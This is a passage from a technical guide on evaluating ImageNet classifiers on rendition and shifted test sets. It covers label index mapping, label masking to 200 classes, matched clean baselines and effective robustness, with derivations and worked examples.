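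ImageNet-A is the exception to the middle row, for the reason above, and partial indexing errors, like the one with the pirate ship, are exceptions to the first. The tester can find these errors by listing accuracy class by class in index order, because accuracy drops sharply at the missing class and stays low from there on.

Models that answer in words have no numbered outputs, but a tester can still match their answers to the wrong classes. Kisel and colleagues found that poor matching was the only reason multimodal language models did worse when they could answer freely.

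### Three ways to store the labels

Publishers of the same test set number its classes differently. TensorFlow's copy of ImageNet-R keeps labels in the range 0 to 999, so a tester can compare them directly with the output of a 1,000-class model. Apple's *Source code for data.datasets.classification.imagenet_r* (2023) numbers the 200 classes separately. It looks up each class in the full ImageNet list, stores the positions, and uses them to translate every label. GitHub's *imagenet a* does the same for ImageNet-A, which is the step the timm user was missing.

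A third version, Hugging Face's *ImageNet-R*, labels each image with its WordNet identifier and its name, as in "n02346627, porcupine". The tester has to map these labels to the classifier's class numbers. The identifier is the safest thing to match on because it means the same class in every copy. Matching on names is riskier because ImageNet has two classes called "crane", a bird and a machine.

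Instead of translating the labels to the range 0 to 999, the tester can use the stored list of positions to select the 200 relevant logits, in order of position, and leave the labels at 0 to 199. Position 2 in the shortened output is then the third class of the test set, which matches its label. Either method works alone, but using both is as bad as using neither, because the code would then compare predictions between 0 and 199 with labels that run up to 999.

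### Classes that match several outputs, or none

ImageNet-R's classes come directly from ImageNet, so each one has exactly one correct output. *'Part'ly first among equals* (2016) tested ImageNet classifiers on images from PASCAL, an older dataset whose 20 everyday classes include "cow", which ImageNet lacks. A tester could count ImageNet's "ox" as a match, but the score would then depend partly on that decision.

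The usual solution is to drop the unmatched classes. ObjectNet shares only 113 of its 313 classes with ImageNet, so Taori and colleagues restricted predictions to the shared ones. If a tester kept the other 200, an ImageNet classifier would be wrong on roughly 64% of the photographs whatever it predicted.

When a test class is broader than ImageNet's classes, the tester needs a list of all the ImageNet classes that belong to it, which WordNet's hierarchy can supply. The robustness library's *Creating a custom dataset by superclassing ImageNet* describes a tool that takes any WordNet identifier and returns the ImageNet classes beneath it. The tester still has to choose an identifier that matches the test class. If the class is "cat", for example, the tester has to decide whether it includes tigers, which belong under "feline" but not under "domestic cat".

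Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, used WordNet in this way for two test sets of video frames. The 30 classes of ImageNet-Vid-Robust cover 293 ImageNet classes. YTBB-Robust comes from YouTube videos, and its 22 classes (24 by Taori and colleagues' count) cover 229. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 67.5% on the first set and 57.0% on the second. After further training on video frames with the sets' own classes, ResNet-50s scored 80.8% and 91.4%.

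The 34-point gain on YTBB-Robust comes partly from learning what video looks like and partly from learning the new classes, and the experiment can't separate the two. Accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on YTBB-Robust less well than on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and Taori and colleagues thought this was probably because YTBB-Robust's categories fit ImageNet's badly. So the 57.0% likely understates how well the original network recognised the objects.

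Training a new network on the broad classes may not be better than mapping an existing network's outputs to them. Shankar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet images with only the 30 video classes as labels. It scored 61.0% on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, 6.5 points below the ordinary network with mapped outputs. They suspect that the network learned less from the coarser labels.

### Pooling the scores

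Once the tester knows that, say, 110 ImageNet classes count as "dog", there are several ways to turn their scores into one. Let $p_k$ be the classifier's probability for fine class $k$, and let $S_c$ be the set of fine classes that belong to broad class $c$. The score of $c$ can be the maximum, the sum or the average:

$$\max_{k \in S_c} p_k \qquad\qquad \sum_{k \in S_c} p_k \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{k \in S_c} p_k$$

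The broad class with the highest score is the answer. The three rules can give three different answers for the same image. Suppose a classifier sees a cartoon bear and produces these (invented) probabilities, with the remaining 20% on classes that the tester ignores:

| Broad class | Fine classes | Maximum | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 110 | 3% | **40%** | 0.36% |
| bear | 4 | **12%** | 30% | 7.5% |
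| knife | 1 | 10% | 10% | **10%** |

All three rules have been applied to the same 16 everyday categories, which together cover 227 of ImageNet's classes. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) took the maximum. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues took the sum in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018). *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) took the average and explained why.

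The reason is a short piece of probability. By Bayes' rule, $p_k$ is proportional to how well the image fits class $k$ times how common class $k$ was in training, which for ImageNet is about 1/1,000. In a test with equally many images of all 16 broad classes, the share of each fine class is $1/(16\,|S_c|)$ instead, if the fine classes within a broad class are equally common. Correcting each $p_k$ for the change and adding up gives

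$$P(c \mid x) \;\propto\; \sum_{k \in S_c} p_k \cdot \frac{1/(16\,|S_c|)}{1/1000} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{k \in S_c} p_k$$

which is the average. If the test set instead had equally many images of every fine class, and so 110 times as many dogs as knives, the correction would cancel and the sum would be right.

Geirhos and colleagues' test had the same number of images in each category, so by this argument their sum favoured dogs. A network that spread its probability evenly over all 227 classes would output "dog" every time. The team reported that ResNet-152 classified almost all images with one kind of distortion as "dog" or "bird". Both categories have many fine-grained classes, so the sum may partly explain this, but it can't explain why the same network classified nearly every very noisy image as "bottle".

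The argument for the average is weaker for renditions, because it assumes that the images within each class are the same kind as in training, and a set of cartoons breaks that assumption. It also relies on probabilities that may be very inaccurate for such images. The maximum is simpler, since it amounts to counting a prediction as correct if the top fine class belongs to the right broad class, and it depends only on the order of the logits. None of the rules is right for every test, so a tester who pools should report which rule they used.

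*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* also considers but rejects retraining the final layer for the 16 categories, because the training choices could bias the comparison. In ShuffleNet, a small network, that layer contains more than half of the parameters.

### Checks before trusting a score

Most of these errors take a few minutes to find:

1. Print the loader's table of folder names and labels, and look up a few classes by hand. Every identifier should appear in ImageNet's list of 1,000, and the number of classes should match the dataset's description.
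2. Run the same code on ImageNet validation photographs of the same 200 classes. With answers restricted to those classes, an ordinary classifier should reach about 90%. Put the 200 folders in a directory of their own, because with all 1,000 folders present the loader's numbering is correct and the error disappears. That is why the timm user's run on the full validation set looked normal.
3. Print the names of the predicted classes next to 20 test images. If the code marks "lighthouse" as wrong under a picture of a lighthouse, the labels are at fault.
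4. Test a strong model and a weak one. If both score about 0.1%, suspect the indices.
5. Compare the result with a published score for the same weights. timm publishes results for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, along with results on clean photographs of the same classes, and according to Hugging Face's *Changelog* its developers rechecked the result files across several software versions in October 2025.

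## Choosing the label set: what restriction and masking do to accuracy

After matching the dataset's labels to the classifier's outputs, the tester has to decide which outputs to consider when picking the prediction. Every picture in ImageNet-R belongs to one of 200 classes, but an ImageNet classifier computes 1,000 logits for it, and the dataset doesn't specify whether to include the other 800.

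Researchers use different label sets, even for the same images. On ImageNet-A, Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, let their networks choose among 200 classes. Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, give the chance level on ImageNet-A as 0.1%, the figure for 1,000 classes. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) covers only the ImageNet-R classes that are also in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and uses ten images per class. That saves computing time, but the result can't be compared with a score on all 200 ImageNet-R classes.

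### Masking step by step

Label masking works on logits that the classifier has already computed, so it needs no training and almost no time:

1. List the positions of the allowed classes. For ImageNet-R these are 200 numbers between 0 and 999.
2. Run the classifier as usual and save all 1,000 logits.
3. Replace every logit outside the list with −∞.
4. Take the highest logit that remains.
5. If the test needs probabilities, apply the softmax now, after the removal.

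Writing 0 instead of −∞ in step 3 is an easy mistake to make, and it is hard to spot. Logits can be negative, so an excluded class with a logit of 0 would win on any image where every allowed logit is below zero. The toy example from the background section would not reveal the error, because "lighthouse" has a logit of 3.5 and would still beat a "comic book" logit of 0. Replacing *probabilities* with 0 is safe, because no probability is lower than that.

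Saving all 1,000 logits in step 2 lets the tester calculate accuracy with and without the mask from a single run.

### What masking can change

Suppose the label set $S$ contains the true label $y$ of every test image. For each image, let $t$ be the top class among all 1,000 and $r$ the top class within $S$. If $t$ is in $S$, then $r = t$, because masking removes only classes that scored lower than $t$. Masking therefore changes the answer only when $t$ is outside $S$, and in those cases $t$ was already wrong because $y$ is in $S$.

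Write $P(\cdot)$ for a share of the test images. Restricted accuracy $A_S$ then splits into two parts:

$$A_S = P(t \in S,\ r = y) + P(t \notin S,\ r = y) = A_{\text{all}} + R$$

The first part equals the unrestricted accuracy $A_{\text{all}}$. The second, $R$, is the share of images whose overall top class is outside $S$ but whose top class within $S$ is correct. Masking therefore adds exactly $R$ to accuracy and never lowers it.

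Now let $O$ be the share of out-of-set predictions, the answers that name a class the test doesn't contain. All of them are errors, which gives a ceiling:

$$A_{\text{all}} \leq 1 - O$$

Here are two invented classifiers, tested on the same 1,000 renditions of 200 classes:

| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Top class is correct | 300 | 340 |
| Top class is wrong but in $S$ | 250 | 460 |
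| Top class is outside $S$, best class in $S$ is correct | 200 | 60 |
| Top class is outside $S$, best class in $S$ is wrong | 250 | 140 |
| **Accuracy with all 1,000 classes** | **30%** | **34%** |
| **Accuracy with the 200 classes** | **50%** | **40%** |

Model A gives an out-of-set answer for 450 images, so its unrestricted accuracy could be at most 55%, even if it classified the other 550 correctly. Masking corrects 200 of those 450 answers. The 250 images where the model confused one allowed class with another stay wrong.

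The ceiling explains how accuracy can collapse on renditions even when a classifier can still tell a drawn lion from a drawn tiger. A few excluded classes that score highly on anything drawn are enough to cause this. If "comic book" is the top prediction for 600 of 1,000 cartoons, unrestricted accuracy is at most 40%, even if the correct class ranks second for all 600.

The same argument applies to any smaller label set that still contains the true label. As the set shrinks, accuracy can only rise or stay the same, and it reaches 100% when each image has one allowed class. If the set leaves out a true label by mistake, accuracy can fall. A restricted accuracy can't be interpreted unless the tester reports the label set used.

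ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 classes, so there are no out-of-set answers to mask. A classifier that labels a sketched lion "comic book" is therefore marked wrong, but it might be marked right for the same drawing in ImageNet-R, where masking removes "comic book" from the possible answers.

### Which excluded classes attract renditions

Rusak and colleagues looked at which wrong answers a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet gives most often. They matched 164 of DomainNet's classes to 463 ImageNet classes and called the result ImageNet-D. For a picture of a bird, any of ImageNet's 39 bird classes counted as correct.

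| Kind of image | Accuracy | Frequent wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 59.9% | No systematic one |
| Paintings | 34.9% | Comic book |
| Clip art | 24.0% | Comic book |
| Sketches | 18.0% | Envelope |
| Infographics | 10.4% | Website |

The team concluded that the network was labeling the style of the picture instead of the object in it. The particular answers make sense given what ImageNet contains. Its comic book images contain drawings, its "website" images have text and boxes like those in an infographic, and its envelopes are pale rectangles with a few lines on them, like many sketches.

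None of these three classes is in ImageNet-R, so a 200-class mask removes them all. ImageNet-A's 200 classes include "envelope", so its mask keeps that one. Classifiers may also mislabel renditions as other classes. "Book jacket" is an obvious candidate, since book covers often carry illustrations, but Rusak and colleagues don't name it among the frequent errors they describe. A tester can check any classifier by counting its out-of-set predictions by class and seeing which classes are most frequent.

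The list doesn't show how much masking will help, so the tester has to apply the mask to find out. If a network puts "comic book" first for a cartoon lion, removing that label gives the right answer when "lion" is second, but not when it is fortieth, with "tiger" and "cheetah" ahead of it.

### Masking as a correction for class frequencies

Masking follows the rule in probability theory for updating predictions when some classes are known to be impossible, although it can look like an unfair advantage for the classifier.

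Let $\pi_{\text{train}}(y)$ be the share of class $y$ in the training data and $\pi_{\text{test}}(y)$ its share in the test data. Assume that the images within each class are of the same kind in both, so that $p(x \mid y)$ doesn't change. This is the label shift of the background section. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,\pi_{\text{train}}(y)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)} \qquad\qquad p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,\pi_{\text{test}}(y)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}$$

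Dividing the second equation by the first cancels $p(x \mid y)$. What remains of $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{test}}(x)$ is the same for every class, so it can't affect the ranking:

$$p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{test}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{train}}(y)}$$

Each ImageNet class makes up about 1/1,000 of the training data. In a test with equally many images of 200 classes, the ratio of test frequency to training frequency is (1/200)/(1/1,000) = 5 for each of those classes and 0 for the other 800. Multiplying the predicted probabilities by these ratios is equivalent to label masking, because it removes the 800 classes and keeps the order of the remaining 200.

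The correction adds $\ln(\pi_{\text{test}}/\pi_{\text{train}})$ to each logit, which is 1.61 for an allowed class and −∞ for an excluded one. Unlike masking, the formula also covers tests with uneven classes. In the toy example, "lighthouse" has a logit of 3.5 and "castle" has 2.0. If the test contained five times as many castles as lighthouses, "castle" would gain 1.61 relative to "lighthouse" and win with 3.61. Correcting for ImageNet's own imbalance matters less, because its largest class has only about 1.8 times as many training images as its smallest, which shifts one logit relative to another by at most 0.57.

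The derivation relies on several assumptions:

- The images within each class are the same kind in training and testing. Renditions break this assumption.
- The classifier's probabilities are accurate on its training distribution. Neural networks are often overconfident, so this holds only roughly.
- The tester knows the class frequencies of the test. For a finished dataset this is easy, but using the exact counts would give the classifier information about the answers, so a tester who does it should report it.
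- Every image belongs to an allowed class.

The first failure does less damage than one might expect. If a test contains no comic books, "comic book" is never the correct label, whatever the pictures look like, so removing that class is correct for cartoons as well as for photographs. But the network learned to rank the remaining 200 classes from photographs, so its ranking may be wrong for cartoons. Masking can't correct this, because it only rules out classes and doesn't adapt the classifier to a new style.

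The formula can also penalize the excluded classes without ruling them out. Suppose that 90% of the images a system will meet belong to the 200 allowed classes and 10% to the other 800, spread evenly within each group. The ratio is then 4.5 for the first group and 0.125 for the second, so an allowed class gains a factor of 36 over an excluded one, or 3.58 in logits. The lighthouse cartoon would get the right label, because the logit for "comic book" would fall from 4.0 to 0.42. A real comic book would still be labeled "comic book" if that logit originally exceeded the others by more than 3.58. Someone has to estimate the 90%, because a benchmark can't supply it.

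### What masking does to confidence

Let $P_S$ be the total probability that the unmasked classifier gives to the allowed classes. Masking divides the probability $p_j$ of each allowed class by this total:

$$q_j = \frac{p_j}{P_S}, \qquad P_S = \sum_{k \in S} p_k$$

Every allowed class therefore becomes more probable. In the toy example, $P_S$ is 43.8%, and "lighthouse" rises from 34.1% to 77.9%. The increase can be much larger. A classifier that gives 98% to "comic book" and 1.6% to "lighthouse" ends up giving "lighthouse" 80%.

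Masking can also lower the classifier's confidence in its answer when it changes that answer. If a classifier gives a picture of a lighthouse 90% for "comic book", 4% for "lighthouse", and 3% each for "castle" and "goldfish", masking "comic book" changes the answer to "lighthouse", with 40% confidence. Masking therefore affects any part of a test that uses probabilities. For example, a confidence threshold for rejecting uncertain answers that works with 1,000 classes may not work with 200.

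Lu and colleagues measured confidence on ImageNet-A with the mask in place. They tested ResNets with 50 to 200 layers, groups of up to 30 ResNet-50s, and ResNets with a small added network for estimating uncertainty. Average confidence in the predicted class ranged from 34% to 42%. Highly confident errors were rare, with fewer than 5% of the images receiving a wrong answer with over 95% confidence. The team considered these levels reasonable, which seems generous since the networks were right less than 10% of the time. The figures can't be compared with confidence measured in a 1,000-class test, which spreads the same 100% over five times as many classes.

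A tester who reports masked probabilities can also report the average $P_S$. A low average means that the classifier gave most of its probability to classes that aren't in the test, which the masked probabilities don't show.

### Measured gains

No published study seems to compare the same classifier's accuracy on ImageNet-R with 1,000 and with 200 allowed classes. The best measurements of masking come from ordinary photographs.

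Wang and Lei (2026) used masking as a control in *SpecDrop*. SpecDrop networks have separate branches for different categories of object, and the user has to supply each image's category. Knowing the category helps a lot with classification, so Wang and Lei also tested other networks with that information. They divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 46 categories, such as "bird" with 59 classes and "carnivore" with 158. For every validation photograph, they removed all logits outside the true category. They did the same on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 classes in 20 groups of five.

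| Test | Network | All classes | True category only | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Ordinary vision transformer | 76.37% | 83.65% | 7.28 |
| ImageNet | Branches, no category supplied | 73.36% | 81.44% | 8.08 |
| ImageNet | SpecDrop | 79.89% | 80.95% | 1.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary ResNet-110 | 74.33% | 85.23% | 10.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | Branches, no category supplied | 63.07% | 78.47% | 15.40 |
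| CIFAR-100 | SpecDrop | 79.23% | 79.23% | 0.00 |

On CIFAR-100, the ordinary ResNet-110 predicted a class outside the true group for 16.3% of the images, so its unrestricted accuracy could not have exceeded 83.7%. Masking added 10.9 points, correcting about two thirds of these errors, so the network had usually ranked the right class above the other four in its group. Choosing at random among the five classes would have corrected only a fifth of the errors.

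Masking did not improve SpecDrop's accuracy on CIFAR-100 because the model had already learned during training to use the category it was given. Across three training runs and 30,000 predictions, it predicted a class outside the true group only once, so masking had almost nothing to correct.

The result for the vision transformer is similar to that for the ResNet-110. Its answers fell in the right category 88.5% of the time, so 11.5% were out of set. The gain of 7.28 points corresponds to about 63% of those out-of-set answers.

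These gains are a poor guide to the gain on ImageNet-R. Wang and Lei's mask depends on each image's true label, so for a photograph of a robin it removes every label except birds. The ImageNet-R mask is the same for all 30,000 images and gives no information about whether a picture shows a bird, which suggests a smaller gain. But classifiers give answers like "comic book" far more often for renditions than for photographs, so there may be more errors to correct. Either effect could be larger.

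Hendrycks and colleagues filtered images for ImageNet-A with two networks, one trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and masked to the dataset's 200, and one trained on only those 200. They report that the two had similar accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the 200 classes, so a tester with a pretrained network can probably mask it instead of retraining it. They give no exact figures for the comparison, though, and the two networks might differ more on renditions.

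### Networks fine-tuned on some of the classes

Masking can also conceal a serious fault. In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) started with a ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They fine-tuned it on renditions of 100 of ImageNet-R's 200 classes, or on sketches of 500 of the 1,000 classes, and then tested it on all the classes of the same dataset. People who adapt a classifier to a new style often do something similar, because they rarely have examples of every class.

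In the team's example with sketches, accuracy rose by roughly 60 points on the classes used for fine-tuning and fell from 23% to 3% on the classes left out. The natural explanation is that the network had forgotten the omitted classes.

To check, the team split each decision into two steps: whether the image belongs to a fine-tuned or an absent class, and which class it is within that group. The second step is a test with a restricted label set, and the network still did it well for the absent classes. Only the first step had failed, because the logits of the fine-tuned classes had become too high relative to the rest, so the network labeled most images of absent classes as fine-tuned ones.

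A second check used the network's features instead of its logits. The team averaged the features over some images of each class, then assigned each test image to the class with the nearest average. By this measure, fine-tuning had *improved* accuracy on the absent classes. The network had learned something about the new style that helped with classes it hadn't been trained on in that style.

The usual training rule suggests why the logits drift. For an image of class $y$, the gradient of the training loss with respect to the logit of class $j$ is

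$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_j} = p_j - \mathbf{1}(j = y)$$

Training moves each logit against its gradient. If class $j$ is absent from the training data, the label $y$ never equals $j$, so the gradient for that class's logit is always positive and every step pushes the logit down.

Mai and colleagues repaired the network by adding the same constant to the logits of all the absent classes. On many of their benchmarks, this fix beat an earlier method designed to prevent the damage during training. A large enough constant acts as a mask that allows only the absent classes. The Bayes correction also adds a fixed number to each logit.

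A tester who evaluated the fine-tuned network on the absent classes, using a mask that allowed only those classes, would have seen a good score and missed that the network was almost useless on them without the mask. The unrestricted score alone would also have been misleading, because it would have suggested that the knowledge was gone when adding one constant could bring most of it back. A low unrestricted score with a high restricted score points to badly scaled logits, which are easy to fix. If both scores are low, the network probably can't distinguish the classes.

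Performance on the absent classes isn't always preserved this well. Training with Adam, a common alternative to the standard training algorithm, caused noticeable damage when the settings were badly chosen, but smaller learning rates and weight decay avoided it.

### The case for restricting the answers

Some of ImageNet's classes overlap so much that a classifier's choice between them is weak evidence of its quality. Hendrycks and colleagues tried to avoid confusion between similar classes in ImageNet-A by choosing 200 distinct ones, leaving out groups such as "honeycomb", "bee", "bee house" and "bee eater", and "sink", "medicine cabinet", "pill bottle" and "band-aid". But without a mask, a classifier can answer with any of the other 800 classes, so this confusion can still occur.

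An out-of-set answer may correctly describe something in the picture. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, found this problem in test sets that were supposed to contain no ImageNet objects. They inspected 400 random images from each of several such sets. In a set of pictures of places, 59.5% of the images they could judge contained an ImageNet object. In one picture of a flying fox, a vision transformer recognised the oranges in the background, and the test counted this as an error. A ResNet-50 classified the same picture as a squirrel monkey, but with so little confidence that the test counted its response as correct.

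ImageNet-R should have less of this problem because graduate students removed images to which a second label applied. In a collection without this check, a better classifier could lose accuracy by recognizing more of what an image shows, which masking prevents.

Restriction also makes comparisons fairer. A network with 200 outputs can't make the out-of-set errors that a network with 1,000 outputs can, and neither can a person choosing from a short list. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel et al. (2025) asked six participants to classify partly covered photographs into ten classes, and limited the models to the same ten. The participants averaged over 93% at every level of difficulty, while most models' accuracy fell sharply. If the models had chosen among 1,000 classes, it would have been unclear how much of the gap came from the longer list.

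### The case against

Masking relies on information about which classes can appear, which may not be available when a system is in use. The developer of an app that identifies objects in paintings, for example, can't promise that users will photograph only 200 kinds of object. The network's own predictions can't replace this information. If the network first predicts a category and every class outside it is then masked, the answer stays the same, because the network's top class is already in that category.

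The knowledge of the group also has to be accurate. The ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 scores 85.23% when masked to the right group and 74.33% without a mask. Masking to a wrong group removes the right class and guarantees an error. If someone supplies the right group with probability $q$, and the mistakes fall at random, accuracy is $0.8523\,q$, so masking helps only if $q$ is above about 87%. The same calculation gives 91% for the vision transformer on ImageNet.

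The other danger is that a masked classifier must assign one of its labels even to an object outside the label set. Lu and colleagues tested their networks, limited to 200 classes, on ImageNet-O, a set of images meant to show objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The ResNets were more confident on these than on ordinary photographs of the 200 classes. This result overstates the problem, because the ImageNet-O images were selected for a ResNet-50's confidence on them. Bitterwolf and colleagues also found ImageNet objects in 20.2% of the ImageNet-O images they could judge. Still, high accuracy on a restricted label set is no evidence that a classifier will detect images that belong to none of its classes.

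Restriction also hides the errors that are most useful for understanding how a classifier handles renditions. A classifier that labels half of all cartoons "comic book" is responding to the style instead of the object, which a test on renditions is supposed to detect. When a mask removes that label, some of those errors become correct answers and the rest look like ordinary confusions between animals or vehicles.

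The label set can also change which model scores higher. In the invented example above, Model B leads by four points with 1,000 classes and trails by ten with 200. The same kind of reversal occurs with real networks. On ImageNet, Wang and Lei's SpecDrop network beats the branched network without category information by 6.53 points when neither has a mask, and loses by 0.49 when both do. The masked comparison is fairer here because SpecDrop already receives the category as an input and the other network doesn't. For two ordinary classifiers on ImageNet-R, neither ranking is more correct in general. The 200-class ranking reflects how well they tell those classes apart, and the 1,000-class ranking also reflects how well they avoid the other 800.

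### Which figure to report

When the test covers fewer classes than the classifier knows, a tester should normally report accuracy both with and without masking, since the masked figure can be computed from the saved logits. It also helps to report the share of out-of-set predictions and the two or three most common ones. For Model A, the full result would be "30% with 1,000 classes, 50% with 200, and 45% of answers out of set". Masking therefore recovered 20 of the 45 points lost to out-of-set answers, and another 25% of the images had already been mistaken for other allowed classes before masking.

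If there is room for only one accuracy figure, the choice should depend on the purpose of the test. Restricted accuracy is the right figure for comparing networks with different output lists, comparing models with people, and comparing results with published ones that used the same 200 classes. It also suits a system that will receive only pictures of the listed classes, such as a machine that sorts a fixed range of products. For a system that will receive arbitrary pictures and must choose among all 1,000 classes, unrestricted accuracy is closer to what users will experience, although it is still optimistic if some pictures show objects outside those classes.

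Whichever figure the tester chooses, the baseline score on ordinary photographs needs to use the same label set. Otherwise the difference between the two scores will combine the effects of the renditions and the mask.

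## Measuring the drop: matched baselines, effective robustness and label errors

The original ResNet-50 classifies 36.1% of ImageNet-R correctly. On ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes, Hendrycks and colleagues measured an accuracy of 92.1%, so the drop is 56 points. Comparing against the model's accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which is about 76%, would understate the drop as 40 points.

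### Matching the baseline

The 92.1% is the *matched clean accuracy*: accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images of the same classes, with the same label set, as the shifted test. It is 16 points above the usual figure for two possible reasons. The 200 classes may be easier than average, and the network has fewer wrong answers to choose from. If $A_{c,s}$ is the accuracy on photographs of $c$ classes with $s$ allowed answers, the difference splits like this:

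$$A_{200,200} - A_{1000,1000} = \underbrace{(A_{200,1000} - A_{1000,1000})}_{\text{easier classes}} + \underbrace{(A_{200,200} - A_{200,1000})}_{\text{fewer choices}}$$

The second term is the gain from label masking, so it can't be negative, but the first could be if the 200 classes were harder than the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues don't report the middle figure, $A_{200,1000}$, so their results don't show how the 16 points divide. If that figure were 82%, for instance, six points would come from the classes and ten from the mask. Because they chose the classes so that mistakes would be egregious, the mask probably removes many look-alikes that the network would otherwise confuse with the right answer. A tester can measure the split for any classifier by running it once on the 10,000 validation photographs of these classes and scoring the saved logits with and without the mask.

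A mismatched baseline distorts comparisons of error rates even more. ResNet-50's error rate rises from 7.9% on the matched photographs to 63.9% on ImageNet-R, about eightfold. If the baseline were its 24% error rate on all of ImageNet, the increase would look less than threefold.

According to *Validation and Benchmark Results*, the notes that accompany timm's published scores, timm calculates the drops on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A from separate clean runs on each set's own 200 classes. It stores these runs in results-imagenet-r-clean.csv and results-imagenet-a-clean.csv. For ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch, which cover all 1,000 classes, it uses the full validation set. The notes also warn that developers use the validation images to choose between versions of a model during training. Clean accuracy may therefore be slightly too high, which would make every drop look slightly too large.

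### A smaller drop can be worse

With a matched baseline, it is tempting to rank classifiers by the size of the drop. Four networks from Hendrycks and colleagues' results show why that fails:

| Network | Matched clean accuracy | ImageNet-R | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.1% | 36.1% | 56.0 |
| ResNet-50 with self-attention | 93.0% | 36.8% | 56.2 |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 74.9% | 31.4% | 43.5 |
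| ResNet-152 | 93.2% | 41.3% | 51.9 |

The adversarially trained network, which was trained on images with adversarial perturbations, has by far the smallest drop of the four, but it recognises fewer renditions than the plain ResNet-50. Its drop is small because its accuracy is 17 points lower than the plain ResNet-50's on photographs and only 5 points lower on renditions. In the extreme case, a program that guesses at random among 200 classes has no drop, because it scores 0.5% on both sets.

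A model can also score worse on this measure when its accuracy improves. Self-attention, which helps a network relate distant parts of an image, raised accuracy on both sets, but the gain was 0.2 points larger on photographs, so the drop grew.

Ranking networks by accuracy on ImageNet-R avoids these absurdities and is the right choice for anyone who only wants to classify renditions. But it doesn't show whether a network is unusually good at renditions or just a better classifier overall.

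### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two hypothetical models. Model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one. Model B scores 90% and 76%. B leads by one point on the shifted test, but its score dropped by 14 points and A's by only 5. They call A more robust, because B's ten-point lead on the standard test should have given it a lead of more than one point on the shifted test.

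How much more depends on how ordinary models behave. Let $\text{acc}_1(f)$ be model $f$'s accuracy on the standard test and $\text{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on the shifted test. Let $\beta(x)$ be the shifted accuracy that one would expect from an ordinary model with standard accuracy $x$. The *effective robustness* of $f$ is the difference between its actual and expected accuracy:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

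To find $\beta$, Taori and colleagues fit a straight line to the accuracies of many ordinary models, after rescaling both axes with the function $\text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. (This function takes an accuracy as its input, so it is separate from the class scores of the same name.) Converted back to accuracies, the line is

$$\beta(x) = \text{expit}\big(w \cdot \text{logit}(x) + b\big)$$

where expit reverses the logit, and $w$ and $b$ are the slope and height of the line.

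The rescaling works with odds, the number of right answers per wrong one. An improvement from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds, while one from 50% to 51% barely changes them, which fits the intuition that the last few points are the hardest to gain. Taori and colleagues also found that it gave the best straight lines. A line through unscaled accuracies can predict nonsense. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* gives one for ImageNetV2:

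$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%$$

For a model with 76% on the original photographs it predicts a sensible 64.2%, but for a model with 15% it predicts −3.6%.

Suppose the shift halves an ordinary model's odds of being correct ($w = 1$, $b = -\ln 2$). Of the two hypothetical models, A has odds of 4 to 1 on the standard test. Halving them gives 2 to 1, an expected accuracy of 66.7%, so A's effective robustness is 75 − 66.7 = +8.3 points. Model B has odds of 9 to 1, which halve to 4.5 to 1, an expected accuracy of 81.8%, so its effective robustness is −5.8 points. A different line would change both numbers, but A's would stay higher as long as $\beta$ rises by more than one point between standard accuracies of 80% and 90%.

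A high $\rho$ can still belong to a bad model, so Taori and colleagues define a second quantity, *relative robustness*. If $f'$ is a modified version of $f$, then

$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_2(f') - \text{acc}_2(f)$$

This is simply the change in shifted accuracy. They argue that a useful technique should make both $\rho$ and $\tau$ positive.

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 shows why both measures are necessary. Its $\tau$ on ImageNet-R is 31.4 − 36.1 = −4.7 points. Calculating its $\rho$ requires a line that predicts ordinary networks' accuracy on renditions from their accuracy on photographs, and a rough one is enough here. The ordinary ResNet-50's odds fall from 11.7 on photographs to 0.565 on renditions, a factor of about 20.6. If every ordinary network's odds fell by the same factor, ResNet-152 would score 39.9% on ImageNet-R, close to its actual 41.3%. An ordinary network that matched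 the adversarially trained network's 74.9% on photographs would score 12.6%. By this estimate, the adversarially trained network has an effective robustness of about +19 points, even though it classifies renditions less accurately than the ordinary ResNet-50.

Taori and colleagues found the same pattern on video. For each main frame in the video test sets, they scored a classifier on its worst answer among the neighbouring frames. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, adversarially trained models had an average $\rho$ of +6.7 points. For the ResNet-50s among them, the average $\tau$ was −8.5, so the original networks did better even on the worst frames. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since one adversarially trained network with extra layers for removing noise from its features reached a $\rho$ of +22.7 and a $\tau$ of +5.7 on ImageNet-R.

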